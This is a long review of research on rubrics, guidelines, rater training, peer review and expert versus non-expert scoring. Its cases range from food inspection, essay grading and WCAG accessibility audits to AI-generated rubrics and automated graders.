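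More importantly, the experiment measured only agreement. The guidelines got people to apply the same rule, but nobody compared their labels with reference judgements to check whether it was the rule the writers intended. The experiment also doesn't show which parts of the guidelines helped. Röttger and colleagues recommend clear instructions for choosing between labels, along with explanations and examples, but an organisation with a limited budget would want to know which to write first.

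Long guidelines also have drawbacks, since raters need time to look things up and may need training before they can apply the text correctly. No guidelines cover every case, so Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement under the prescriptive paradigm as a sign that either the raters misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate.

A list of labels won't show which of these happened. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record the guideline behind each label as well as the label. Suppose two raters fail the bar chart from the travel page, one citing a guideline on missing data and the other a guideline on short texts. They agree on the score, but a supervisor can see that they disagree about what is wrong with the chart. Without the record, that disagreement would stay hidden until they gave different scores to a short text that left out nothing important.

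### Clarifying the doubtful cases

Instead of trying to write complete guidelines, an organisation can look for the cases that confuse people and settle those. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, tested a procedure for doing this with the question "Is there a dog in this image?" The question is less simple than it looks, since someone might count a wolf, a cartoon, a statue or a stuffed toy. The procedure has three stages:

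1. Find. Workers read the question and see one ambiguous example, such as a toy dog. They search the internet for another image that the question leaves unclear, and add a short tag describing the problem, such as "robot dog".
2. Resolve. The requester, who is the person commissioning the labels, looks through the images and clicks to mark each useful one as a "yes" or a "no". There is no need to rewrite the instructions.
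3. Label. The software adds the marked examples to the instructions, with the "yes" cases first. Workers then label the real images using the expanded text. If a sample of their labels is still poor, the requester can repeat the first two stages.

Workers were quite good at the first stage, especially when they could see what earlier workers had found. Of 15 images collected this way, 14 were plausible cases of ambiguity, compared with 9 of 15 when workers searched alone. The difference in useful new cases was much smaller, at 5 to 4. Workers also found ambiguities that the researchers had missed. One submitted an image of a Chihuahua with the tag "toy dog", and the researchers, who had been thinking only of children's toys, learned that this is a term for small breeds.

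To test the labelling stage, the researchers built six tasks from three questions about dogs. Each question had two possible meanings, one more intuitive than the other. For example, "Is there a dog in this image?" could cover only dogs, or also wolves and foxes because the requester wants to train a model to avoid animals. The reference judgements followed the requester's intended meaning. Nine workers labelled images under each of five versions of the instructions.

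Workers who saw randomly chosen examples were almost always more accurate than those who saw none, and ambiguous examples helped more than random ones. Tags without images worked better than ambiguous examples and, surprisingly, better than tags and images together. Pradhan and colleagues suggest this is because an image may represent its concept badly. Each version had nine workers, so the exact order of the clarified versions may not hold elsewhere, but a short description of a type of case plausibly teaches more than a single example does. W3C's failing examples don't cover images like the bird logo, and a tag such as "true description, but misses the image's purpose" would fill that gap.

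The clarifications also helped with some cases they did not mention. Workers who learned that a robot dog should get a "no" became better at rejecting stuffed toys. They improved less on wolves and foxes, because knowing whether a wolf counts does not help someone recognise one. Similarly, clarifying an accessibility rubric would not help raters judge alt text they cannot see.

Workers in the study also shared some mistakes. In two of the tasks with less intuitive or easily confused meanings, workers saw random examples, and the majority vote of all nine was wrong on more than half of the ambiguous images.

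The evidence favours clarification, but it comes from a fairly easy setting. The researchers acted as the requesters, so they knew exactly what they wanted. Some of their test images came from the workers' search for ambiguous cases, so the instructions often covered the kinds of image in the test. A technical standard would also need a requester who could resolve the doubtful cases correctly, and specialists may disagree about some of them, such as the greenhouse photograph.

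The best-known experiments on rewriting specialist text for lay readers come from the law. In *Making Legal Language Understandable* (1979), Robert and Veda Charrow played standard jury instructions to people and asked them to explain each one in their own words. People explained the instructions better after the researchers simplified the grammar and vocabulary. In *Improving the Ability of Jurors to Comprehend and Apply Criminal Jury Instructions* (1982), Laurence Severance and Elizabeth Loftus found that clearer wording also helped people apply the law to new situations, which is closer to scoring with a rubric. But Thomas and Hogue's analyses of reasonable doubt suggest that better understanding need not make verdicts more accurate. The order of questions may also matter. In a study by Simon and Mahan, cited by Balagopalan and colleagues, jurors were less likely to convict if they first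 estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act.

### Who writes the rubric

Organisations that need thousands of rubrics increasingly ask an AI model to write them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares such rubrics with human-written ones, using 1,147 pairs of AI responses, each with a reference judgement about which response is better. The researchers chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confidently worded. Experts wrote 2 to 10 yes/no criteria for each pair after seeing only the user's request, so they could not tailor the criteria to a response they already preferred.

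The researchers then asked two people experienced in evaluating language models to judge 100 of the pairs using each kind of rubric. They gave the same task to Gemini, Google's AI model, which had written the generated rubrics.

| Judge | Accuracy with human-written rubrics | Accuracy with Gemini's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so experienced people using the generated rubrics were only 11 points above chance. In one example, a user asked for a program that would convert every query from one database language to another. The human-written rubric required a response to admit that this was unrealistic and to say which queries it covered. The generated rubric instead required particular software libraries that the user had never mentioned. It therefore favoured a response that falsely claimed to cover everything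 over one that admitted its limits.

Anyone who followed the generated rubric would get this pair wrong. An expert might notice the problem and overrule the rubric, but a non-expert has less reason to distrust it. This suggests that a bad rubric could do at least as much harm to non-experts, although the study did not test non-experts.

No human raters worked without a rubric, so the results don't show how much of the 31-point gap comes from good rubrics helping people and how much from bad ones misleading them. There is a hint in the results for automated judges, where one version of Gemini scored 56.4% on the full benchmark with no rubric, 58.0% with its own and 85.3% with the human one. For that judge, the generated rubrics barely helped but did no harm overall. People might well have done better than 56% without a rubric, in which case the generated rubrics harmed them.

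The number of criteria does not explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues examined five methods for generating rubrics. Human rubrics typically had four to six criteria, while four of the methods produced more than that and three of those produced more than 13. No method recovered more than 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. Yet the same version of Gemini reached 75.4% with just two randomly chosen human criteria. To improve a rubric, writers should probably first check whether it includes the few requirements that decide the hard cases.

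### Specific questions or a general scale

Shah, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *TN-Eval*, kept the documents fixed and changed the form of the rating. They worked with five therapists to write a rubric for therapy session notes. Nine other licensed therapists then rated notes on 50 conversations. Some notes were written by therapists and the rest by two language models, and each note received two independent ratings.

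Under the rubric, the raters assessed completeness by checking whether the note contained each item on a list, such as the client's symptoms or the date of the next appointment, rather than by giving an overall mark. For conciseness, they marked each sentence as serving an item on the list or as unnecessary. For faithfulness, they compared each sentence with the transcript of the session. The raters also scored the same three qualities on a general five-point scale.

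| Quality | Krippendorff's alpha, rubric | Krippendorff's alpha, five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Conciseness | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Faithfulness | 0.62 | 0.18 |

Agreement on the general scale was little better than chance, and two therapists typically differed by about 1.6 points on the 1-to-5 scale. The comparison with the rubric isn't entirely fair, because the rubric's alpha describes small decisions about items or sentences, while the other describes ratings on a scale. Two therapists can easily agree that a note lacks an appointment date and still disagree about how much that matters. With the rubric, though, the people who design the scoring rule make that second judgment instead of the individual rater.

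The form of the rating also changed which notes scored higher. On the five-point scale, the models' notes scored 4.68 and 4.90 for faithfulness, and the therapists' notes scored 4.43. When raters checked each sentence against the transcript, the therapists' notes scored 87% and the models' notes 69% and 72%. Shah and colleagues think that fluent writing biased the five-point ratings. This seems likely, though the paper is inconsistent about whether the raters knew who had written each note.

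All the raters were licensed therapists, so the study shows that expertise alone doesn't make a general scale reliable, but it didn't test whether non-experts could use the rubric. The researchers believe non-experts could check sentences against a transcript. Checking whether a note identifies a client's "stage of change", one of the items on the list, would probably require more background.

### Removing parts of the rubric

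Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, used automated judges to find out which parts of a rubric matter. The full rubrics came from Taiwanese national examinations and contained criteria with defined levels, plus an official answer if the examination board had published one. Six configurations of two language models marked eight sets of answers to 12 questions, first with the full rubric, then without the criteria and levels, and finally without the official answer as well.

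Removing the criteria and levels made almost no difference. Reliability, measured as an intraclass correlation for a single judge, was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628 and the judges gave higher marks. The effect was greatest on questions where judges could check responses only against the official answer. On a mathematics question that the judges could solve themselves, they distinguished good answers from bad ones as well without the official answer as with it.

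This is only indirect evidence about people, since no human marked the answers. The language models already knew a lot about the subjects, so with an official answer they could presumably recognise a correct answer in different words, or work out how much credit an incomplete one deserved. A person without training in chemistry might be unable to do either, and so could need the criteria that were redundant for the models. The other half of the result, that judges who can't work out an answer need the official one, is more likely to apply to people, and non-experts should need it even more.

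The result also depends on the question having a right answer. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer, and whichever text they had, the judges gave the models' essays nearly the same marks. Lin could not determine whether the essays were equally good or the judges were unable to tell them apart.

For alt text, the equivalent of an official answer would be a specialist's own text for each image, such as "International Travel" for the globe. Writing one for every image on every website would use up the specialist time that the organisation was trying to save. Official answers make more sense when many people or models respond to the same task. A doctor could write one answer to a medical question, and non-experts could compare hundreds of responses with it.

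### Doing without criteria

Comparative judgement removes the criteria altogether. Judges make only pairwise choices, and each piece of work appears in many pairs. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927. A common modern form estimates the quality θ of each piece from the results:

log [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = θ(A) − θ(B)

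If A is one unit better than B, judges should choose A about 73% of the time. A judge's severity cancels out in a pairwise choice, so the formula has no term for it. Judges also don't have to interpret a phrase such as "equivalent purpose".

In *Peer assessment without assessment criteria* (2014), Ian Jones and Lara Alcock had 194 first-year mathematics students take a written test on their understanding of calculus and then compare one another's scripts in pairs, with no marking scheme. To measure reliability, the researchers randomly divided the students into two groups and compared the scores each group produced. These agreed well, and the students' scores were also close to those from expert mathematicians. Scores from judges without the mathematical background agreed less closely with the experts' scores.

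The students produced good scores by comparative judgement without a rubric, but they had studied the subject and just sat the test, so they already had a reasonable idea of what a good answer looked like. The method does without written criteria by relying on criteria that the judges already know. People who have never used the standard may have no suitable criteria to rely on, and they will tend to choose the longer or neater script.

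The pairs in RubricBench illustrate the danger, at least for automated judges. Without a rubric, seven language models chose the better of two responses between 39% and 57% of the time. Five did better than chance, but none by much. If lay judges shared a preference for length or polish, the split-group test would not reveal it.

Comparative judgement also wouldn't give the travel agency a pass mark, so someone who knows WCAG would still have to decide how high a text must rank to pass.

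## Experiments on training, examples and discussion among raters

An organisation that has settled the wording of its rubric can still change how it prepares its raters. Preparation may teach raters what the terms mean, for example that "equivalent purpose" is not the same as "accurate description". It may make them stricter or more lenient, until they fail about as many images as their colleagues do. Or it may teach them to see defects they used to miss, such as the missing alt attribute on the ornamental swirl. Most experiments report a single result, such as the number of defects found, so it often takes some work to tell which of these effects produced it.

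### Training and visual aids for inspectors

In *Improving Inspector Performance Through Training and Visual Aids*, Chaney and Teel (1967) divided experienced inspectors of machined metal parts into four comparable groups. They prepared each group differently and measured the change in the number of defects it found.

| Preparation | Change in defects found |
|---|---|
| None | No change |
| Training | 32% more |
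| Visual aids | 42% more |
| Training and visual aids | 71% more |

The combined gain is close to the sum of the two separate gains (74%), which suggests that the training and the aids mostly helped with different things. Without either, the inspectors missed many defects despite having done this work for some time. But these figures don't include how many sound parts the inspectors rejected, so some of the gain may come from inspectors becoming stricter.

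The visual aids were simplified drawings of the parts, with the dimensions and tolerances to check. A tolerance is the amount by which a part may differ from its specified size. For example, a specification might call for a hole 10 mm wide with a tolerance of 0.1 mm. An inspector who has only the text must find the right hole, look up both numbers, work out that anything from 9.9 to 10.1 mm passes, and repeat this for every other feature without skipping one. A drawing with the limits printed beside each hole removes most of this work without changing the requirement or explaining it any better.

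Visual aids can help more with the many requirements that have no numerical limit. For example, foundries often judge the surface of a metal casting against a comparison plate, a sample that shows how rough a surface may be. The inspector only has to decide whether the casting is rougher than the sample, rather than remember where the limit is from a written description. This is much like a pairwise choice in which one of the two items is the pass mark.

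An accessibility specialist could make something similar for charts by writing one alt text that only just passes, so that raters can see how much detail is enough. Short tags helped workers more than pictures did in the dog-labelling experiment, but those workers needed to know which kinds of thing counted as a dog, which a short tag can convey.

Training can also improve how inspectors search for defects without improving how they judge what they find. In *Better Than Hit or Miss*, Peters, Stone and colleagues report that foundry inspectors examine more of a casting's surface after they learn to scan it systematically. Telling acceptable surfaces from unacceptable ones remains a problem, and both kinds of error cost money. Customers may return castings with missed defects, and workers spend time grinding away harmless irregularities that inspectors have marked.

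Researchers can test the two tasks separately to find out which one is causing trouble. *Quality control in the optical industry* (2009) describes an experiment in which 18 expert and novice inspectors of eyeglass lenses looked for defects and judged whether lenses were acceptable, sometimes as separate tasks and sometimes together. Experts and novices differed in speed and errors, and the researchers based a training programme for new inspectors on these differences. An organisation could test raters of alt text in a similar way, by showing them the text of every image in one session and having them find it themselves in another.

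Raters sometimes disagree for reasons that more training would not fix. *Training's the Problem, Or Is It?* (1985) describes a task force that struggled to get consistent evaluations of rejected parts. The operators were using different equipment at different magnifications, so some could see defects that others could not.

### Food inspectors who scored the same restaurants

The best evidence on discussion among raters comes from restaurant inspection. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial with the public health department of Seattle and King County. The inspectors were trained professionals, so they already knew the standard, but it still left them a lot to decide. Ho notes, for example, that health codes require "adequate spacing" between foods. The federal model food code also runs to nearly 800 pages.

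The county was considering signs in restaurant windows that would summarise inspection results, and many of its staff doubted that inspections were consistent enough. Becky Elias, who managed the food programme and ran the trial with Ho, told Stanford Lawyer that inspectors mostly work alone. Restaurant owners would tell them that the last inspector had done things differently, and this made inspectors doubt one another.

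Starting in 2014, the researchers randomly assigned half of the inspection staff to peer review. For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague, outside the areas either of them usually covered. They took turns leading the inspection, but each scored the restaurant independently before they compared forms. The group also met weekly to discuss the code, and the department used the joint results to identify the most confusing items and develop guidance and training on them. The other half of the staff carried on as before.

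The order matters because, if the inspectors had talked first, the more confident one might have persuaded the other, and nobody would have learned how they differed.

*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that two inspectors who saw identical conditions cited major code items differently in 60% of inspections. In one restaurant, two inspectors watched someone prepare Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether to cite a violation.

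The 60% is a share of inspections, not of individual items on the inspection form, which listed 52 possible violations. If two inspectors had a 98% chance of agreeing on each item, independently of the other items, they would still differ on at least one item in about 65% of inspections. So the figure does not mean that the inspectors disagreed about most of what they saw. High agreement on single items would not be very impressive either, since most restaurants don't commit most violations.

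The department also played down the figure, though it had an obvious interest in doing so. Public Health Insider's *Two heads are better than one* (2016) says that staff generally agreed on the risks in a restaurant but differed in how they recorded potential violations. Ho and Elias say that staff differed both in how large they judged the risks to be and in how they interpreted the code. Both accounts could be partly right. The owner of a fast-food chain complained that some inspectors had only given verbal advice about problems instead of writing them down. Inspectors like these had seen the defect and understood the rule, but had a high threshold for recording a violation.

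Inspectors agreed more on the more serious violations. Ashwood, Elias and Ho (2021), in *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure*, analysed 378 of the joint inspections and compared "critical" violations, which are more directly linked to illness, with the rest. Among violations that inspectors cited equally often, the odds of agreement were about 1.8 times as high for the critical ones.

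### What the inspectors' clarifications looked like

Elias (2017), in *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar*, recreated one of the weekly discussions for a conference. It covered a rule that lets a kitchen keep food out of the refrigerator or off the heat for up to four hours. The exercise divided the rule into five requirements and stated how much discretion the inspector had on each.

| Requirement | Inspector's discretion |
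|---|---|
| The food is a working supply, or ready to eat and for immediate consumption | None |
| The kitchen has written procedures | Some, about how detailed they are |
| The food starts at 41°F (5°C) or 135°F (57°C) | None on the requirement, some on how to verify it |
| Someone has marked the food | None on the requirement, some on the form of the marking |
| The kitchen serves or discards the food within four hours | None |

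The inspectors then applied these requirements to short scenarios. In one, a school cafeteria posts its written procedures on the wall, puts out an unrefrigerated salad bar at 11 and throws away the leftovers at noon. Most of the food comes straight from the refrigerator, but the beans come from cans stored at room temperature. This is a violation because the beans started too warm. Someone who remembered the rule only as "four hours" would have passed the salad bar.

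In another scenario, a restaurant does everything properly but can't find its written procedures, and no inspector has found it using the rule before. The inspector may mark the restaurant as compliant, note the missing document, and check again at the next visit.

The second column of this table is unusual and useful because it shows raters which disagreements are mistakes and which are legitimate differences. Without it, a supervisor might try to eliminate differences that the standard allows, or accept ones that it doesn't. A rubric for alt text could likewise state that raters have no discretion over whether a linked image's alt text needs to give the link's destination, but some over how much of a chart's detail belongs in the short text.

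### The effect on later inspections

Ho compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups did independently, to see whether peer review changed their ordinary work. Peer review increased the number of violations that inspectors detected and scored by 17% to 19%. The increase came mainly from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, so the differences between inspectors appeared to shrink.

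An example shows how these results fit together. Suppose a lenient inspector cites 4 violations per visit and a strict one cites 8. If the lenient inspector starts citing 6 and the strict one still cites 8, the average rises 17%, from 6 to 7, and the gap between them halves.

This result suggests that the inspectors became more alike in strictness, but the trial can't show that nothing else changed. The inspectors studied the code together, so some of them probably learned what certain items meant. They also learned where to look for violations. Ray Solis, who had 18 years of experience, routinely asked deli managers to take apart their meat slicers, because a slicer can be clean outside and dirty inside. Three colleagues mentioned learning from him. An inspector who starts checking inside slicers will find more violations without becoming stricter.

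There were also no reference judgements for the independent inspections, so nobody can say how many of the additional violations were correctly recorded. Ho and Sherman (2017), in *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, nevertheless describe the trial as having improved accuracy as well as consistency. If the lenient inspectors had been right to ignore some trivial matters, peer review would have made them more consistent but less accurate. It seems more likely that they had been missing or excusing real violations, but the trial did not measure this.

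Ho and Elias report that substantial differences between inspectors remained after the trial, and the county designed its restaurant ratings partly to compensate for them. Ho acknowledges that the results may not extend beyond food safety. He and Sherman say that theirs is the only randomised trial of peer review in a government agency and that the public sector needs much more study. The large number of inspections also provides less assurance than it might seem to, because the researchers assigned inspectors rather than individual inspections to the two groups, so one unusual inspector could affect hundreds of results.

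Peer review also takes time. Elias estimated that it raised each inspector's annual time for training, meetings and quality checks from 145 hours to 189, or from 7% to 9% of working hours. An organisation that uses non-experts because expert time is scarce can more easily spare its raters' time to score the same pages in pairs. But two newcomers who both misread "equivalent purpose" will confirm each other's mistake, so someone who knows the standard has to settle the questions that the pairs bring back.

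### Short training and feedback for newcomers

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tried to prepare complete newcomers in a few minutes to judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. The task suits an experiment because the researchers know for certain who or what wrote each text. Untrained people who read stories, news articles and recipes could not tell the output of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, from human writing any better than by guessing.

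The researchers then gave each new group detailed instructions, examples with explanations, or pairs of human and machine texts to compare. Accuracy rose to 55% at best, and it did not improve significantly across the three kinds of text. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the result remains a useful warning that raters can read sensible instructions and good examples and still not be able to do the task.

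Later research suggests that people can learn to recognize AI-generated text in other ways. In *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer had people judge 300 non-fiction articles, some of them written by much stronger models than GPT-3. The majority vote of five frequent users of language models was wrong about only one article. These users had received no special training and had presumably learned what such text looks like by reading a lot of it. However, the researchers did not assign people to use language models, so frequent users may differ from others in more than practice.

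In *Humans Can Learn to Detect AI-Generated Texts, or at Least Learn When They Can't*, Milička and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one by a human and one by GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. They randomly assigned half of the participants to learn after each pair whether they had been right, while the others found out only at the end. The participants who received immediate feedback became more accurate and better at judging when they were likely to be wrong. Those without it made most of their errors when they felt most confident.

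Many of the participants had started with false beliefs about how machine text reads, for instance that it would be stiff. Instructions can correct such a belief only if their writer knows that raters hold it. Feedback doesn't require that knowledge, because it shows raters when they are wrong, whatever the reason. Since these participants chose between two texts, they must have improved by learning to see a difference between them, not by becoming more or less strict.

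Feedback requires reference judgements, and raters will learn any mistakes in them. Raters who are told only that they were wrong also have to guess why. Someone who marks the greenhouse photograph as a fail and learns that it should pass might conclude that photographs don't need descriptions. One sentence explaining the rule on decorative images would prevent that. Ho and Sherman conclude from studies of employees that another kind of feedback, telling people how they rank against their colleagues, does not appear to work well.

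### Teaching assistants who did not follow the rubric

Raters can also disagree with a rubric they understand. Yerushalmi, Sayer and colleagues (2017), in *Physics graduate teaching assistants' beliefs about a grading rubric*, studied 15 first-year graduate students who were training to teach introductory physics. They knew the physics, but the marking standard was new to them. It required students to explain their reasoning and gave credit for drawing a diagram, stating the relevant principles and justifying their use.

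The teaching assistants marked two solutions to the same problem, first by any method they liked and later, after a class discussion about marking, with the rubric. At the end of the semester, they marked both again without the rubric. Both solutions reached the right answer, but one showed its reasoning, including some mistakes, while the other was brief and explained almost nothing. The researchers had written the rubric, and they used the scores they agreed on as the reference judgements.

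| | Detailed solution: mean (standard deviation) | Brief solution: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rubric | 7.93 (1.24) | 7.07 (2.71) |
| With the rubric | 7.98 (0.70) | 6.07 (1.68) |
| End of semester, without the rubric | 8.16 (1.60) | 7.65 (3.10) |
| Researchers, with the rubric | 6.50 | 4.00 |

With the rubric, the teaching assistants' scores were less spread out but still far from the reference scores. The rubric closed about a third of the gap on the brief solution and none of it on the detailed one.

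The brief solution did not justify its use of any physical principle, but 60% of the teaching assistants gave it credit for doing so. They thought a student who had reached the right answer must have understood the reasoning. One said he used to answer questions the same way, and another said a student under time pressure had probably done part of the work in his head. Over half complained that the rubric was too constraining, and one admitted he had taken some ideas from it without following every instruction.

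These raters understood the word "justified" and could see that the justification was missing, but they thought the student deserved the marks anyway. The class discussion, in which the instructor argued for asking students to show their reasoning, did not change their minds, and more definitions would not have either. Telling them plainly that they must not award marks for reasoning they had only inferred might have helped, although some might have ignored this too.

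The study was small, with 15 people and two solutions, and had no comparison group. The teaching assistants did the final exercise without the rubric, so it showed that they hadn't adopted the rubric's values, but not whether they could still use it. Most organisations don't need raters to adopt a standard's values, as long as they apply the text in front of them. But a lay rater may have opinions as firm as the teaching assistants'. Someone who thinks a blind visitor deserves to hear about every picture on a page may keep failing empty alt attributes long after learning that the standard allows them.

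### Essay raters and qualification tests

In *Using FACETS to Model Rater Training Effects* (1998), Sara Cushing Weigle had eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters score essays from an English placement test before and after training, and analysed the scores with a many-facet Rasch model. Before training, the inexperienced raters tended to be more severe and less consistent. Afterwards, the two groups were closer and most raters were more consistent, but raters still differed significantly in severity.

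Weigle concluded that training is better at making each rater consistent than at making raters give the same scores. The Rasch correction for severity requires raters to be consistent but doesn't require them to agree with each other, so an organisation that plans to use it can spend its training time on consistency and on the meaning of the criteria.

*A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment* (Attali, 2016) tested a much shorter training programme. People with little or no experience scored 20 essays and saw the correct score after each one. These essays also served as a qualification test, and only people who scored them accurately enough went on to score more. Their scoring was broadly similar in quality to that of experienced raters.

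This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to use non-experts, but it combines the effects of training and selection. The people who passed may have learned from the feedback, or they may have been good at judging essays from the start. An employer can use the method without knowing which, but someone training a fixed group of staff can't, because those who fail the test are still on the staff. Most adults have also read and written essays at school, so they start with more relevant background than a newcomer to WCAG would.

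A qualification test needs enough items to distinguish good raters from lucky ones. Suppose the test has 10 yes/no items and the pass mark is 8. A rater who is right 70% of the time will pass about 38% of the time, and a rater who is right 90% of the time will fail about 7% of the time. With 40 items and a pass mark of 32, these figures fall to about 11% and 2%.

The choice of items matters as much as their number. A test of only missing descriptions and obviously good ones would pass everyone who thinks "equivalent purpose" means "accurate description". It needs items like the bird logo, where this natural misreading gives the wrong answer. Comprehension checks, which some researchers have used to screen lay raters of AI advice, have a similar weakness, because a rater can correctly repeat the definition of a decorative image and still fail to recognise one.

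### How long the effects last

*Rater Characteristics and Rater Bias* (Lumley and McNamara, 1995) followed raters of spoken English in a test for health professionals through two training sessions about 18 months apart and a later round of real testing. Raters differed substantially in harshness despite the training, and its effects did not appear to last long. This suggests recalibrating raters before each round of scoring rather than treating one good result as permanent.

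Elias's charts for King County compare the two groups' independent inspections up to week 25, which is about nine weeks after the last joint visit if the count began with the peer review. A longer comparison became impossible when the department extended peer review to everyone, with joint inspections every month or two. Later events suggest that strictness also depends on how the scores are used. After the county began displaying restaurant ratings in 2017, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, but independent observers found no matching improvement in the kitchens. Ho and Elias concluded that the ratings had made inspectors more lenient.

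There is less evidence about how long people remember what terms mean or how to spot a defect. Milička and colleagues measured the benefit of feedback within a single session, so it might have disappeared a week later. The closest equivalent to preparing a new rater is the training government employees receive before they start making decisions, but Ho and Sherman found virtually no systematic research on it. They cite reviews of continuing medical education that found small benefits, mostly from longer, interactive sessions in small groups.

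A visual aid avoids much of this problem because nobody has to remember it. An inspector with the limits printed beside each hole can use them as easily after a year as on the first day, provided the drawing is still at hand and matches the specification. The physics teaching assistants' scores were least spread out while they had the rubric in front of them. When they marked without it at the end of the semester, their scores were slightly more spread out than at the start.

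## Experts and non-experts given the same standard

An organisation that uses non-experts needs to know how far their scores would differ from a specialist's. The most direct way to find out is to have both groups score the same work with the same rubric. Few researchers have done this, and most of them recruited only a handful of non-experts. Still, the results differ enough between studies to suggest where non-experts are likely to struggle.

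### Web pages judged against WCAG

While drafting WCAG 2.0, W3C described a requirement as reliably testable by people if W3C believed that "at least 80% of knowledgeable human evaluators would agree on the conclusion". This benchmark is less demanding than it sounds. If 80% of evaluators fail a page and 20% pass it, two evaluators chosen at random will agree only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The share of evaluators who agree on a conclusion also can't fall below 50%, because at least half must give the same answer to a pass/fail question.

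Giorgio Brajnik, Yeliz Yesilada and Simon Harper tested W3C's expectation in *Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?* (2012) by asking 25 experienced evaluators to audit four web pages that differed in layout, complexity and accessibility. The evaluators almost never reached 80% agreement. They averaged between 70% and 75%, with an error rate of about 29%. Novices with some training agreed with one another about as often as the experienced evaluators did, but were 6% to 13% less accurate, which measuring agreement alone would not have shown.

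*Testability and Validity of WCAG 2.0* (2010), an earlier paper by the same team, reports the two kinds of error separately. It compared 22 experts with 27 non-experts, again on four fairly complex pages. About half of the success criteria did not reach 80% agreement, and agreement was about 6% lower among non-experts than among experts.

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 20% | 42% |
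| Real problems missed | 32% | 49% |

The non-experts did worse on both counts, so they were less able to tell an accessible page from an inaccessible one, not just stricter or more lenient.

When a single specialist is the reference, a lay rater's measured accuracy also depends partly on the specialist's own errors. If the specialist's pass/fail verdicts were wrong 29% of the time, a lay rater who never made a mistake would match the specialist on only 71% of items. A lay rater who was right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the specialist's, would match on about 63%.

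Brajnik and his colleagues found that combining the findings of two experienced evaluators who had worked separately gave the best results. Even this caught at most 76% of the real problems, with 24% false alarms. Evaluators who discuss a page before reaching a verdict might do better, but the study didn't test that.

In *On the Testability of WCAG 2.0 for Beginners* (2010), by Fernando Alonso and colleagues, students on an intensive accessibility course checked the same web page by hand against the 25 success criteria at level A, the lowest of WCAG's three levels of conformance. The students could reliably test only eight of the criteria. Those eight might change with a different page. For example, beginners would easily agree about captions on a page without video, but their agreement would not show whether they can recognise a bad caption.

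### Office staff grading essays and biology answers

RAND, an American research organisation, has tried a similar comparison on written answers. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) mainly studied automated graders, but they also recruited six staff members without the relevant expertise.

Three administrative assistants graded essays by American school students on a scale from 1 to 6. Each graded a different set of 47, so each of the pilot's 141 essays had one non-expert score. The assistants first practised on eight items and saw the reference score after each one. The reference scores came from two or three expert graders per essay, who typically had about ten years' scoring experience.

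Three research assistants, none with more than introductory college biology, each graded all of a language model's answers to 48 specialised biology questions. They had no training. Each question had its own checklist of 1 to 22 points, and the assistants scored each point 1 or 0. The reference score was the average from three biologists with doctorates.

| Mean error, as a share of the scale | Essays | Biology answers |
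|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 15.9% | 18.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with the same rubric | 13.4% | 12.0% |

The main text gives 14% for the non-experts in biology instead of 18.7%. The lower figure comes from a regression that controls for differences between graders, and it appears to be the error of the assistant used as the regression's baseline. If so, the other two assistants averaged about 21%. Other tables put the error on essays at 15.6% and 13.2%, so these figures are best treated as approximate.

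An average error of 16% on a six-level scale, or about 0.8 of a point, does not show that a rater can tell good essays from bad ones. If the experts' scores roughly followed a normal curve around 3.5, with a standard deviation of 1 point, someone who gave every essay 3.5 without reading it would also be off by about 0.8 of a point on average. A correlation with the experts' scores, or the error at each level of the scale, would show whether the assistants did better than this.

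The pilot also compared the assistants with the combined judgement of several experts, but did not report how far a single expert's scores differed from it. A teacher with ten years' experience would also differ from the combined score by some amount, so the assistants' shortfall is their error minus the teacher's.

Dev and colleagues call the pilot small and preliminary, and report that it could not reliably detect differences as small as those they observed between people and GPT-4.1. The raters were colleagues who happened to be available, so they may not resemble people hired through an online platform. The report is also inconsistent about web searches. One passage mentions instructions discouraging them, while an appendix says the assistants were neither encouraged nor discouraged. This matters most for the biology answers, because an assistant who looked up an unfamiliar term was no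 longer relying on the rubric alone.

Tests on the automated graders provide some evidence about elaborate rubrics. The researchers gave the graders the experts' original rubric and then more complicated versions of the instructions. For one version, a language model rewrote the rubric with more concrete rules, a description of the grader's role and examples of difficult cases. For another, the model split the essay rubric into a tree of weighted criteria and subcriteria. For a third, software repeatedly adjusted the instructions to reduce errors on practice material.

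GPT-4.1's error on the essays was 13.4% with the original rubric, 13.1% with the rewritten one and 13.6% with the tree, so neither alternative made much difference. The automatically adjusted instructions raised the error to 20.2%. On a separate task, judging whether a model had complied with a harmful request, the rewritten rubric raised GPT-4.1's error from 9.8% to 43.6%.

In one partial exception, the researchers also had the models judge each checklist point separately on the biology answers. This made GPT-4.1 slightly worse, but it reduced the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weakest grader on this task with the original rubric, from 26.3% to 15.5%. A grader that struggles with a long checklist may benefit from judging one point at a time. The research assistants already judged each point separately, and nobody tested the rewritten rubrics on people.

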